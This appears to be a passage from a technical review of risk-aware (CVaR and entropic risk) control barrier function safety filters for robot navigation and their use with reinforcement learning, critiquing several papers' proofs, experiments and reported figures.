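With β = 0.01, the filter found no permitted command at some step in 119 of the 120 runs. Its collision rate of zero is therefore almost no evidence of safety, because the robot might have hit something had those runs continued. The adaptive filter found a permitted command at every step but had seven collisions, which is consistent with such a high ceiling. The best competitor was CrowdNav++, a learned policy without a safety filter, which succeeded in 83.3% of runs and collided in 16.7%.

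The ablation separates the two ideas. The table combines its success rates with those above.

| | Fixed β = 0.01 | Fixed β = 0.99 | Adaptive β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0.8% | 57.5% | 85.9% |
| Enlarged zone | 68.1% | 74.1% | 91.7% |

Each idea helps without the other. The rise in success rate from 85.9% to 91.7% could be chance, especially as the two figures seem to come from different sets of runs (the ablation percentages are impossible with 120 runs, but all fit 135). The effect on collisions is clearer, with the adaptive filter's rate falling from 13.3% with plain distance to 5.8% with the enlarged zone. A collision cone combined with adaptive β succeeded in 54.8% of runs.

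With plain distance, the filter with β fixed at 0.99 ran out of commands in almost a third of its runs, while the adaptive filter, with a ceiling of 0.5, never did. Because β = 0.99 permits every command that a lower β permits in any given state, the adaptive filter must have gained by being strict early, not by relaxing β at the last moment. Its early strictness kept the robot out of states where no β would have helped, but it also made successful runs slower, at 13.9 seconds on average compared with 9.2 seconds for the fixed 0.99.

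Wang and colleagues also found that their method did better with moderate noise than with none. Without noise there is only one possible next score, so its CVaR is the same at every β and adjusting β has no effect. With noise, the spread of the samples acts as a safety margin that β can widen or narrow. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the adjustable margin, and that a filter with no noise model but a variable radius might do about as well. The paper doesn't compare its method with such a filter, or with a moderate fixed β such as 0.1 or 0.5, which a practitioner would probably try first.

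More noise made every method worse, but the adaptive one kept the highest success rate. It did not keep this advantage in a harder setting with 20 obstacles and a robot that has to steer, where *DiffCVaR* measured its success rate at 52%. A web page about the work, *Risk-Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation*, mentions hardware-in-the-loop tests, but the paper reports only simulations.

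### Commands that act only after several steps

The cart in these examples stops after each step, so a command changes the next score. When a vehicle has momentum, the force applied now changes its speed at the next step but its position only at the step after that, so a condition on the next position does not depend on the command. Such a constraint has relative degree two. One remedy is to include the stopping distance in h. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems*, by Liu and Belta, instead applies the barrier condition twice.

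Without noise, the construction starts from the margin by which the ordinary condition holds, ψₜ = hₜ₊₁ − αhₜ. It then treats ψ as a barrier function itself and requires ψₜ₊₁ ≥ αψₜ. Written out, this is

hₜ₊₂ ≥ 2αhₜ₊₁ − α²hₜ,

and the command does affect hₜ₊₂. If ψ starts at zero or more it stays there, so the ordinary condition holds at every step and h never becomes negative.

Suppose a cart with momentum is 2 m from the wall, moving at 0.5 m per step, with α = 0.6. After the next step it will be 1.5 m from the wall whatever it does. The distance after that must be at least 1.2 × 1.5 − 0.36 × 2 = 1.08 m, so the cart has to slow to 0.42 m per step. If its brakes can slow it only to 0.45 m per step, the problem has no solution, although the cart is still more than a metre from the wall.

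Liu and Belta restore feasibility with an auxiliary variable a, a positive number that multiplies h. The filter chooses the future value of a together with the command, and a separate barrier condition keeps a positive. In the example, with a equal to 1 at the first two steps, the requirement becomes

aₜ₊₂hₜ₊₂ ≥ 1.08.

Braking to 0.45 gives hₜ₊₂ = 1.05, so raising a by 3% is enough. For a constraint that the command affects immediately, the same method amounts to replacing α with αaₜ/aₜ₊₁, which makes the decay factor adjustable, much like β in Wang and colleagues' method. No positive a can make a negative hₜ₊₂ acceptable here, so the filter may let the cart approach the wall faster but not hit it at that step. The filter may still let the cart reach a state from which it cannot stop in time.

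With noise, the risk value of the twofold margin must be at least zero. That margin includes the disturbances of both steps, because the command must be applied before either is known. The proof uses the diversification axiom, ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), to work back from the margin to h. Liu and Belta print the related mixture axiom with the inequality reversed, as Singletary and colleagues did, but the direction matters here because the proof works only with the correct one.

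The proof has a second gap that is harder to close. It shows that the risk value of a·h is at least zero and then divides by a. Positive homogeneity allows this only if a is a known constant, but the filter sets a in response to the robot's state, so a is random when viewed from the start of the run. If the score is −1 or 0.5 with equal probability, and a is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, then a·h has a positive mean of 0.125 even though h has a negative mean of −0.25. The enlarged safety zone relies on the same kind of mistake. A weaker result still holds for constraints that the command affects immediately. Because a is known when the filter acts, the one-step exit probability from a safe state is at most β.

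Liu and Belta simulated a wheeled robot steering around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1 m, in 50 steps of 0.1 s, using α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and 20 disturbance samples. The controller minimized tracking error, effort and risk together rather than filtering a nominal command. Only the version with the auxiliary variable stayed solvable within the motor limits. After they widened the limits for the others, a version with CVaR but no auxiliary variable also avoided the obstacle, while one that ignored the noise drove into it. The full method also hit the obstacle at higher values of β.

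The results are single trajectories, and the noise was large. Its standard deviation was 0.2 m per step, which would grow to 1.4 m over the run if the robot did not correct for it. The printed program has only 20 slack variables for two independent disturbances with 20 possible values each, so it does not seem to cover all 400 combinations.

### Cooperative sensing and a trial on a real car

Better sensing also helps keep the filter solvable, because a narrower distribution over an obstacle's position leaves more permitted commands at the same β. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Cooperative Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the multi-modal sensing paper, combines a laser scanner, a camera and radio messages about the obstacle's position. Each source supplies a Gaussian distribution. The method merges these into a Wasserstein barycentre,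 a kind of average of distributions, and the filter applies CVaR to samples from it.

In one dimension, this average has a standard deviation equal to the weighted average of the sensors' standard deviations. With standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 1 m and the paper's weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the result is 0.32 m, about three times the laser scanner's. If the sensor errors are independent, the standard error of the merged position is only about 0.22 m, so the filter is more cautious than its data require.

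In simulation, a pedestrian or cyclist crossed the car's path. The table shows the percentage of 100 runs in which the car kept the minimum clearance.

| Filter | Low noise | Poor GPS | Poor GPS and biased radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the sensors, no risk measure | 100% | 67% | 92% |
| Barycentre, no risk measure | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Barycentre with CVaR | 100% | 97% | 100% |

CVaR clearly helped when the GPS was poor. Both filters without CVaR did better in the last column, which was meant to be the hardest case, than with poor GPS alone, probably because the bias happened to push the estimate to the safe side. In the simplest filter's successful runs with poor GPS, the closest distance between centres averaged 6.4 m, while failure meant coming within 2.8 m. A position error of half a metre can hardly explain that difference. Some failures may have been steps at which the solver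 found no command.

Chang and colleagues argue that the filter's problem is feasible as long as it is convex. That doesn't follow, since u ≥ 1 and u ≤ 0 are both convex constraints and no number satisfies both. They admit that the problem can become infeasible very close to an obstacle, for example after a late detection. They leave such cases out as rare and extreme, even though that is when a car most needs its safety filter.

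The filter also ran on a full-size autonomous car, where it avoided a moving obstacle under the poor-GPS setting. This shows that a CVaR filter can run in real time on a real vehicle. The paper reports one trajectory and no failure rate, and its parameter list omits the risk level.

### Choosing β and α

The designer chooses β from the required probability of a safe run. A 95% guarantee over a hundred steps allows an exit probability of about 0.0005 per step. Without further assumptions, β has to equal that number. If the score is Gaussian, β can be as large as about 0.00135, because CVaR is stricter than a chance constraint at the same level. A designer who has too few samples to estimate a tail this small should shorten the horizon the guarantee covers or use a bound based on the covariance.

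With β fixed, α determines how far from danger the robot settles and whether it can recover from a bad step. If the nominal controller keeps pushing, the slipping cart at β = 0.05 comes to rest 0.52/(1 − α) metres from the wall. If it then slips 1 m from that point, it must retreat (1 − α) metres to satisfy the filter. It can retreat at most 0.3 m, so α must be at least 0.7, which puts the resting point at 1.73 m. A stricter α therefore makes the filter easier to solve here but keeps the cart farther from the wall. The value of α also depends on the control rate, so 0.7 applied once a second corresponds to 0.7^0.1, or about 0.965, applied ten times a second.

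The next step is to simulate the robot in realistic crowds and record, at each moment, the smallest β for which a command exists. If this value often exceeds the chosen β, raising β should be the last resort because it leaves the cause in place. Slowing the robot down, detecting obstacles earlier or including the stopping distance in h removes the cause.

Some steps will remain unsolvable, so the filter needs a fixed order in which to relax its settings. From a safe state, it makes sense to relax α first, because even at α = 0 the CVaR of the next score must be at least zero, which keeps the exit probability at or below β. At 0.4 m from the wall, lowering α to 0.45 gives the cart a permitted command at β = 0.05. At 0.04 m, even α = 0 is not enough, and β has to rise to about 0.11. If β would have to exceed its ceiling, the filter can apply the command with the highest CVaR and log the event.

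Final tests should count collisions and unsolvable steps separately, and include a filter with β fixed at the ceiling as a baseline. As with the sample bound on VaR, they need about 300 independent runs without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 1%.

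## Combining the filter with reinforcement learning

Many nominal controllers now come from reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error. The policy, usually a neural network, turns observations into commands. After each step the robot receives a reward, such as points for progress towards the goal or a large penalty for a collision. The return is the total reward over a run, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count less. Training runs the policy many times, mostly in simulation, and adjusts the network to raise the average return.

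A policy with a good average return can still cause rare accidents. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, add that when collisions are rare, training includes few examples of the consequences of unsafe commands, which makes it slow and unstable. To control the risk, a designer can constrain the return of the whole run, put a barrier filter on a finished policy, or train the policy with the filter in place.

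### CVaR of the whole return

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot to maximize its mean return subject to

CVaR_β(return) ≥ c.

The threshold c follows a moving average of the β-quantile of the policy's own returns rather than a safety requirement, so the constraint requires better tail returns as the policy improves.

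They trained policies at five risk levels β between 0.05 and 0.75, plus an ordinary policy, on flat simulated ground, then tested all six under eight conditions absent from training. With drifting velocity measurements or delayed commands, the β = 0.05 policy had nearly twice the mean return of the ordinary one. The ordinary policy did best on a slope and with altered motor gains, and the β = 0.25 policy did best with changed friction and outdated observations.

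Since no β was best everywhere, Zeng and Dixit use a bandit algorithm to choose a policy at run time. It tries each policy once, then repeatedly picks the one whose average return plus an uncertainty bonus is highest. In tests with three policies on a real Unitree Go2 robot, the algorithm settled on the one with the highest reward within about two minutes on flat ground and on a ramp. The third test surface was turf with soft cones hidden under it.

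| Policy | Success on the ramp | Success on the turf | Reward per second on the turf |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05 | 55% | 85% | 1.01 |
| β = 0.25 | 70% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Ordinary | 30% | 55% | 1.09 |

These percentages fit 20 trials per policy, not the 15 that the paper states. On the turf, the β = 0.05 policy stayed upright most often, but the bandit eliminated it because it earned the lowest reward. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their selection rule does not account for risk and does not favour a safer policy with a lower reward.

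A constraint on the return can also fail to prevent collisions. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per metre on a 100 m route and loses 20 points for a collision. If it collides once in every run, each return is 80, so CVaR_β(return) ≥ 70 holds at every β. Other methods keep safety costs separate from rewards. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both limit the CVaR of the accumulated cost. The latter discounts later costs, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 300 steps ahead counts about 5% as much as one now.

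Without discounting, a limit on the CVaR of the cost can be quite strong. Let the cost be 1 for a run with a collision and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of a collision. The CVaR of the cost is then p/β, or 1 if p exceeds β, so limiting it to 0.5 at β = 0.1 limits collisions to 5% of whole runs. A CVaR barrier needs a β of about 0.0005 to guarantee the same limit over a hundred steps. But the limit on the cost holds only if training succeeds, and only on average over the starting states and disturbances in the training runs, and it does not block dangerous commands at run time.

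### A learned value function as the barrier

A barrier filter blocks unsafe commands, and the easiest way to use one is to train the policy as usual and then treat it as the nominal controller. The designer still has to find a barrier function whose safe set the robot can stay in. In *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Lederer, Noorani and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find this function too, extending their earlier work on inhibitory control.

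They first define a cost that is high in unsafe states and train a backup policy whose only aim is to keep future costs low. The value function V(x) is the expected discounted sum of those costs from state x. If a threshold ξ̄ is low enough, no unsafe state has V(x) ≤ ξ̄, so

h(x) = ξ̄ − V(x)

is a barrier function. A separate training run produces the policy for the actual task. At each step the filter then picks the command nearest to that policy's command for which

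(1/θ) log E[exp(θV(x⁺))] ≤ ξ, where ξ is below ξ̄.

The paper uses entropic risk, not CVaR, although it writes the risk parameter as β. As in the earlier work, the entropic risk of the next score must be at least a fixed margin, here ξ̄ − ξ, so the exit probability at each step is at most exp(−θ(ξ̄ − ξ)).

Filters in crowds sometimes reach steps at which no command satisfies the condition, and the backup policy helps with this. If it meets the condition from every state in the safe set, the filter can always fall back on its command. Lederer and colleagues prove that this works for some θ and ξ, provided that some policy can bring the costs down fast enough and unsafe states are costly enough. They show that the mean of V(x⁺) stays below ξ̄, then choose θ small enough that the entropic risk is close to the mean.

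But a small θ weakens the guarantee. A one-step exit bound of 5% requires ξ to be 30 below ξ̄ at θ = 0.1, and 300 below at θ = 0.01. In the main experiment ξ was a little over 600, so a gap of 300 would be very large. If θ is too high, no command satisfies the condition for any ξ below ξ̄.

Reversing the exponential bound also shows when a policy is unsafe. If (1/t) log E[exp(t h(x⁺))] ≤ −m at some state for some positive t and m, the probability that the next score h(x⁺) is at least zero is at most exp(−tm). One such state rules out a safety claim for the whole set. Some policies meet neither the safety condition nor this one, so their safety remains undecided.

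A simulation of a vehicle passing a round obstacle compared the entropic condition with a plain safety margin. Only the vehicle's vertical position was uncertain. Lowering ξ kept the vehicle away from the obstacle on all sides. Using entropic risk with θ = 10 kept it away above and below but let it come close at the sides, where vertical uncertainty hardly changes the distance to the obstacle.

The main experiment used Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-dimensional running robot with an uncertain body mass. The reward favoured speed, but the safety rule set a speed limit. Raising θ or lowering ξ reduced both the violations and the reward. A filter that planned ten steps ahead had about as many violations as the entropic filter at a high θ but earned less reward. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover this test, because the filter was allowed to violate its condition at a penalty. The body mass also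 stays the same throughout a run, so the steps are not independent, and multiplying the one-step probabilities, as is usual, is not justified.

For disturbances with a known bound, a second version of the method gives a guarantee over unlimited time. It covers the safe set with a grid of test points and limits how much V can change between them. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For six variables and a spacing of one twentieth of the set's diameter, the paper's formula gives 216 million points, and the failure bound is multiplied by that number.

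### Training with the filter in place

Adding a filter to a finished policy can leave the robot stuck, because a policy that has learned to drive through gaps the filter forbids will keep proposing the same command. Running the filter during training exposes the policy to these corrections, but the learning algorithm also has to account for them. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, point out that a standard algorithm learns from the command the policy proposed, although the robot carried out a different one. The filter then acts like part of the unknown physics, and its abrupt corrections near danger make learning difficult.

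Emam and colleagues instead compute the training losses with the corrected command and differentiate through the quadratic program. They get the derivatives by solving a linear system based on the program's optimality conditions. Training is slower because it requires solving batches of quadratic programs, but at run time the robot still solves only one per step.

The cart shows what these derivatives do. With Gaussian slips of standard deviation σ, the filter returns

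u = min(u_nom, (1 − α)h − κσ), with κ = φ(z)/β.

If the nominal command is below the limit, a small change in u_nom changes u by the same amount, and β has no effect. Above the limit, u_nom has no effect, and raising β is the only way to move the cart further. At 2 m from the wall with α = 0.5, σ = 0.3 m and β = 0.05, the limit is 0.38 m, and raising β by one percentage point adds about 2 cm. If the policy also chooses β, a reward for progress therefore pushes β up whenever the filter intervenes, and only the collision penalty pushes it down.

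*Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) reports that this kind of end-to-end training often gives better task performance than corrections made after training. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that training converges when a barrier program is solved at every step of a run, even if the gradient is approximate. This appears to be the first convergence proof for this type of filter.

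Other methods put the barrier into the training objective. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes several that add barrier terms to the policy's loss. Yang and colleagues train the policy with both a barrier term in the reward and a filter, then remove the filter after training. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. Removing the filter saves computation on the robot, but the barrier theorem no longer applies, so the only evidence for safety is empirical. The method uses no risk measure and instead prepares the policy for uncertainty by training it in randomized simulations.

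A learning algorithm can also tune the decay factor instead of β. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2025) replaces the constant decay factor with a learned function, in a controller that plans a few steps ahead under a chance constraint. Unlike learning β, this leaves the guarantee intact, because every allowed decay function still requires the next score to be at least zero with the same probability. The method assumes that a suitable command always exists, and the paper tests it on a linear system in simulation.

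### Learning the command, risk levels and margins together

*DiffCVaR* trains a policy through a CVaR filter for a wheeled robot in a crowd. The robot controls its speed and turn rate. Every 0.1 s, the method goes through these steps:

1. The policy network receives the last three observations of the robot, its goal and up to 20 obstacles, arranged as a graph.
2. It outputs a nominal command u_nom, a risk level βᵢ for each obstacle i and an extra radius ΔRᵢ around it.
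3. A quadratic program takes the three nearest obstacles and finds the command closest to u_nom that meets a CVaR condition for each.
4. The robot carries out that command. During training, it earns 20 points for reaching the goal, loses 20 for a collision and otherwise earns points for progress.
5. The training algorithm passes gradients back through the quadratic program to all three outputs of the policy.

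In the tests, the risk levels for the three obstacles shared a budget and had to add up to exactly 0.5. The policy could therefore be stricter about one obstacle only by being more lenient about another. To become more cautious overall, it had to enlarge the extra radii.

The obstacles' velocity noise follows a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted combination of Gaussian distributions called modes. An obstacle keeps roughly to its course with probability 60% and swerves left or right with probability 20% each. Let Hᵢ be the quantity that the barrier condition requires to be nonnegative for obstacle i, ḣᵢ + a₀hᵢ, with the extra radius included in hᵢ. In mode m it is Gaussian with mean μᵢₘ(u) and standard deviation σᵢₘ, and the filter requires

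μᵢₘ(u) − κ(βᵢ)σᵢₘ ≥ 0 for every mode m.

As with a single Gaussian, each constraint is linear in the command, so three obstacles with three modes each give nine linear constraints.

These constraints imply a chance constraint for the mixture. In each mode the mean is at least κ standard deviations above zero, so Hᵢ is negative with probability at most Φ(−κ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At β = 0.1 this bound is 4.0%, well below the 10% a chance constraint would allow. The probability for the mixture is the weighted average over the modes, so the same bound applies. The constraints can be much stricter than necessary, because a swerve with a 1% probability must satisfy the same constraint as the most likely course.

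The separate constraints are not sufficient for a CVaR constraint on the whole mixture, although *DiffCVaR* also describes them that way. Suppose there are two equally likely modes. In one, H is Gaussian with mean 17.55 and standard deviation 10, and in the other it is exactly 0. At β = 0.1, κ is 1.755, so both modes have a CVaR of zero and pass. The worst 10% of the mixture consists of the 2% of outcomes that are below zero and 8% that are exactly zero, and its average is about −0.8. The wide mode passes on its own because positive outcomes in its worst 10% offset the negative ones, but in the mixture, zeros from the other mode replace those positive outcomes.

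Setting the threshold to zero in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows that the error is limited. At β = 0.1, the mixture's CVaR cannot fall below −0.16 times the weighted average of the modes' standard deviations. That average is 5 in the example, whose CVaR reaches the limit of −0.8. A designer could restore the CVaR guarantee by adding the magnitude of this limit to the required margin in every mode, and the filter would still be a quadratic program. The error doesn't affect the paper's bound on the probability of a safe run, which uses only the chance constraint.

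### Results in crowds

The main comparison used 20 obstacles in a 12 m by 12 m space, with 500 runs per method. BarrierNet, an older method, also trains a policy through a barrier program but assumes no noise.

| Method | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive CVaR barrier, no learning | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| CVaR barrier with fixed β, no learning | 54.6% | 45.4% |
| Deterministic barrier, no learning | 57.0% | 43.0% |
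| Learned policy without a filter | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| The same policy with a CVaR filter added afterwards | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| BarrierNet | 83.2% | 16.2% |
| *DiffCVaR* | 97.0% | 2.6% |

Without learning, the three barriers performed too similarly to rank with 500 runs each, so CVaR showed no visible benefit. The paper attributes their collisions to steps at which no command satisfied the constraints. Adding a filter to an already trained policy helped a little. The best of these combinations, which used a version of CrowdNav++ that predicts where people intend to go, reached 68.6%. Both methods that trained through the filter did much better.

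The harder tests still used the policy trained with 20 obstacles. With 30 obstacles, *DiffCVaR* succeeded in 88.2% of runs, collided in 7.8% and ran out of time in 4.0%. The learned policy with an added filter succeeded in 48.2%. When the obstacles' radius was increased from 0.4 m to 0.5 m, *DiffCVaR* succeeded in 95.2% of runs and the policy with an added filter in 58.2%. These tests did not include BarrierNet, the closest competitor.

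An ablation with 20 obstacles separates the learned risk levels from the learned radii.

| | Fixed risk levels | Learned risk levels |
|---|---|---|
| Extra radius fixed at 5 cm | 84.8% | 85.4% |
| Extra radius learned | 92.0% | 97.0% |

Learning the risk levels made almost no difference with a fixed radius but added five percentage points with a learned one. Learning the radius had the larger effect in both cases. A practitioner with limited time should probably start by learning the radius, which doesn't require a risk measure.

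The ablation also includes a policy with the graph-based network but no filter, which succeeded in 80.4% of runs. That is 22 percentage points more than the unfiltered policy in the main comparison, so the network itself explains much of the lead that the method trained through the filter has over the filter added afterwards. No experiment adds a CVaR filter to this stronger policy after training, so it is hard to separate the benefit of training through the filter from the benefit of a better network.

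The reported travel times are inconsistent. The main comparison gives 6.86 s for successful runs of *DiffCVaR*, while the ablation gives 14.42 s for the same method with identical success, collision and timeout rates. The harder tests give 16.25 s and 14.47 s, which makes the longer time more plausible. In the ablation, the policy without a filter took 6.36 s. If the longer time is right, the filter improves safety but more than doubles the travel time, and the claim that the method stays efficient is hard to defend.

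### The formal guarantee at the tested settings

The low collision rate owes little to the formal guarantee. If the three nearest obstacles share the budget of 0.5 equally, each has β = 1/6, which makes κ about 1.5 and Φ(−κ) about 6.7%. The three together allow a failure probability of about 20% per step. A trip of 6.86 s has about 69 steps, so the guaranteed probability of a safe trip is

(1 − 0.20)⁶⁹ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷,

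or roughly 2 in 10 million. For a trip of 14.42 s it is about 1 in 100 trillion. A 95% guarantee over 69 steps would require a total β of about 0.002 instead of 0.5, and the filter would probably run out of permitted commands much more often.

Even this weak guarantee depends on assumptions that the tests did not meet. The filter accounts for only the three nearest obstacles, so the bound doesn't cover the other 17. The program's slack variables also let the robot violate the CVaR condition on some steps, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

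The simulator gave the filter the true noise parameters. The paper suggests that a learned motion predictor could supply them on a real robot but doesn't test one. Prediction errors would affect both the quadratic program and the risk levels, since the policy learned to choose those levels with correct parameters.

### Survival as an exponential criterion

It is also possible to learn safe behaviour without a barrier function or a risk level. Lin and colleagues start from the probability of staying safe for n steps. Let d(x, u) be the probability that the next state is safe. If E* denotes an average over runs in which every unsafe move has been removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, then

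P(safe for n steps) = E*[exp(Σ log d(x_t, u_t))],

where the sum runs over the n steps. Dividing the logarithm of this probability by n and letting n grow gives a long-run survival rate λ. If exp(λ) is 0.99, the probability of still being safe shrinks by about 1% per step.

Maximizing λ is a risk-sensitive control problem, and learning algorithms with exponential criteria already exist for such problems. The term "risk-sensitive" is slightly misleading here. The formula has the form of entropic risk with θ = −1, a sign that would normally favour risk, but the exponential only turns a sum of logarithms back into a probability. The criterion therefore measures only survival and puts no extra weight on the worst runs.

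The method uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value for each state-action pair and updates it after each step. An emergency controller learns quickly to maximize survival against the worst action of a regular controller. The regular controller learns more slowly to minimize the average cost of the task, using transition probabilities adjusted to favour states from which long survival is likely.

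Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency controller's values converge. If some emergency action always keeps the robot safe, whatever the regular controller does, the final policy keeps it safe forever with probability one. This guarantee doesn't cover random exploration during training or a policy whose training is stopped early.

The tests used a 5 by 5 grid with three hazardous cells and a simulated car task reduced to 169 safe states. Averaged over 100 training runs per task, the learned policies had no violations, while two competing methods had high violation rates and reached the goal less often. But all the methods could choose an emergency action called Shield, which blocks any move into a hazard, so the agent only had to learn to keep Shield on, not how to avoid hazards itself. The car task also violates one of the assumptions behind the convergence proof. The method relies on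 a table, which would be far too large for a robot with many continuous state variables. A practical version would have to replace the table with a neural network, which the proof doesn't cover.
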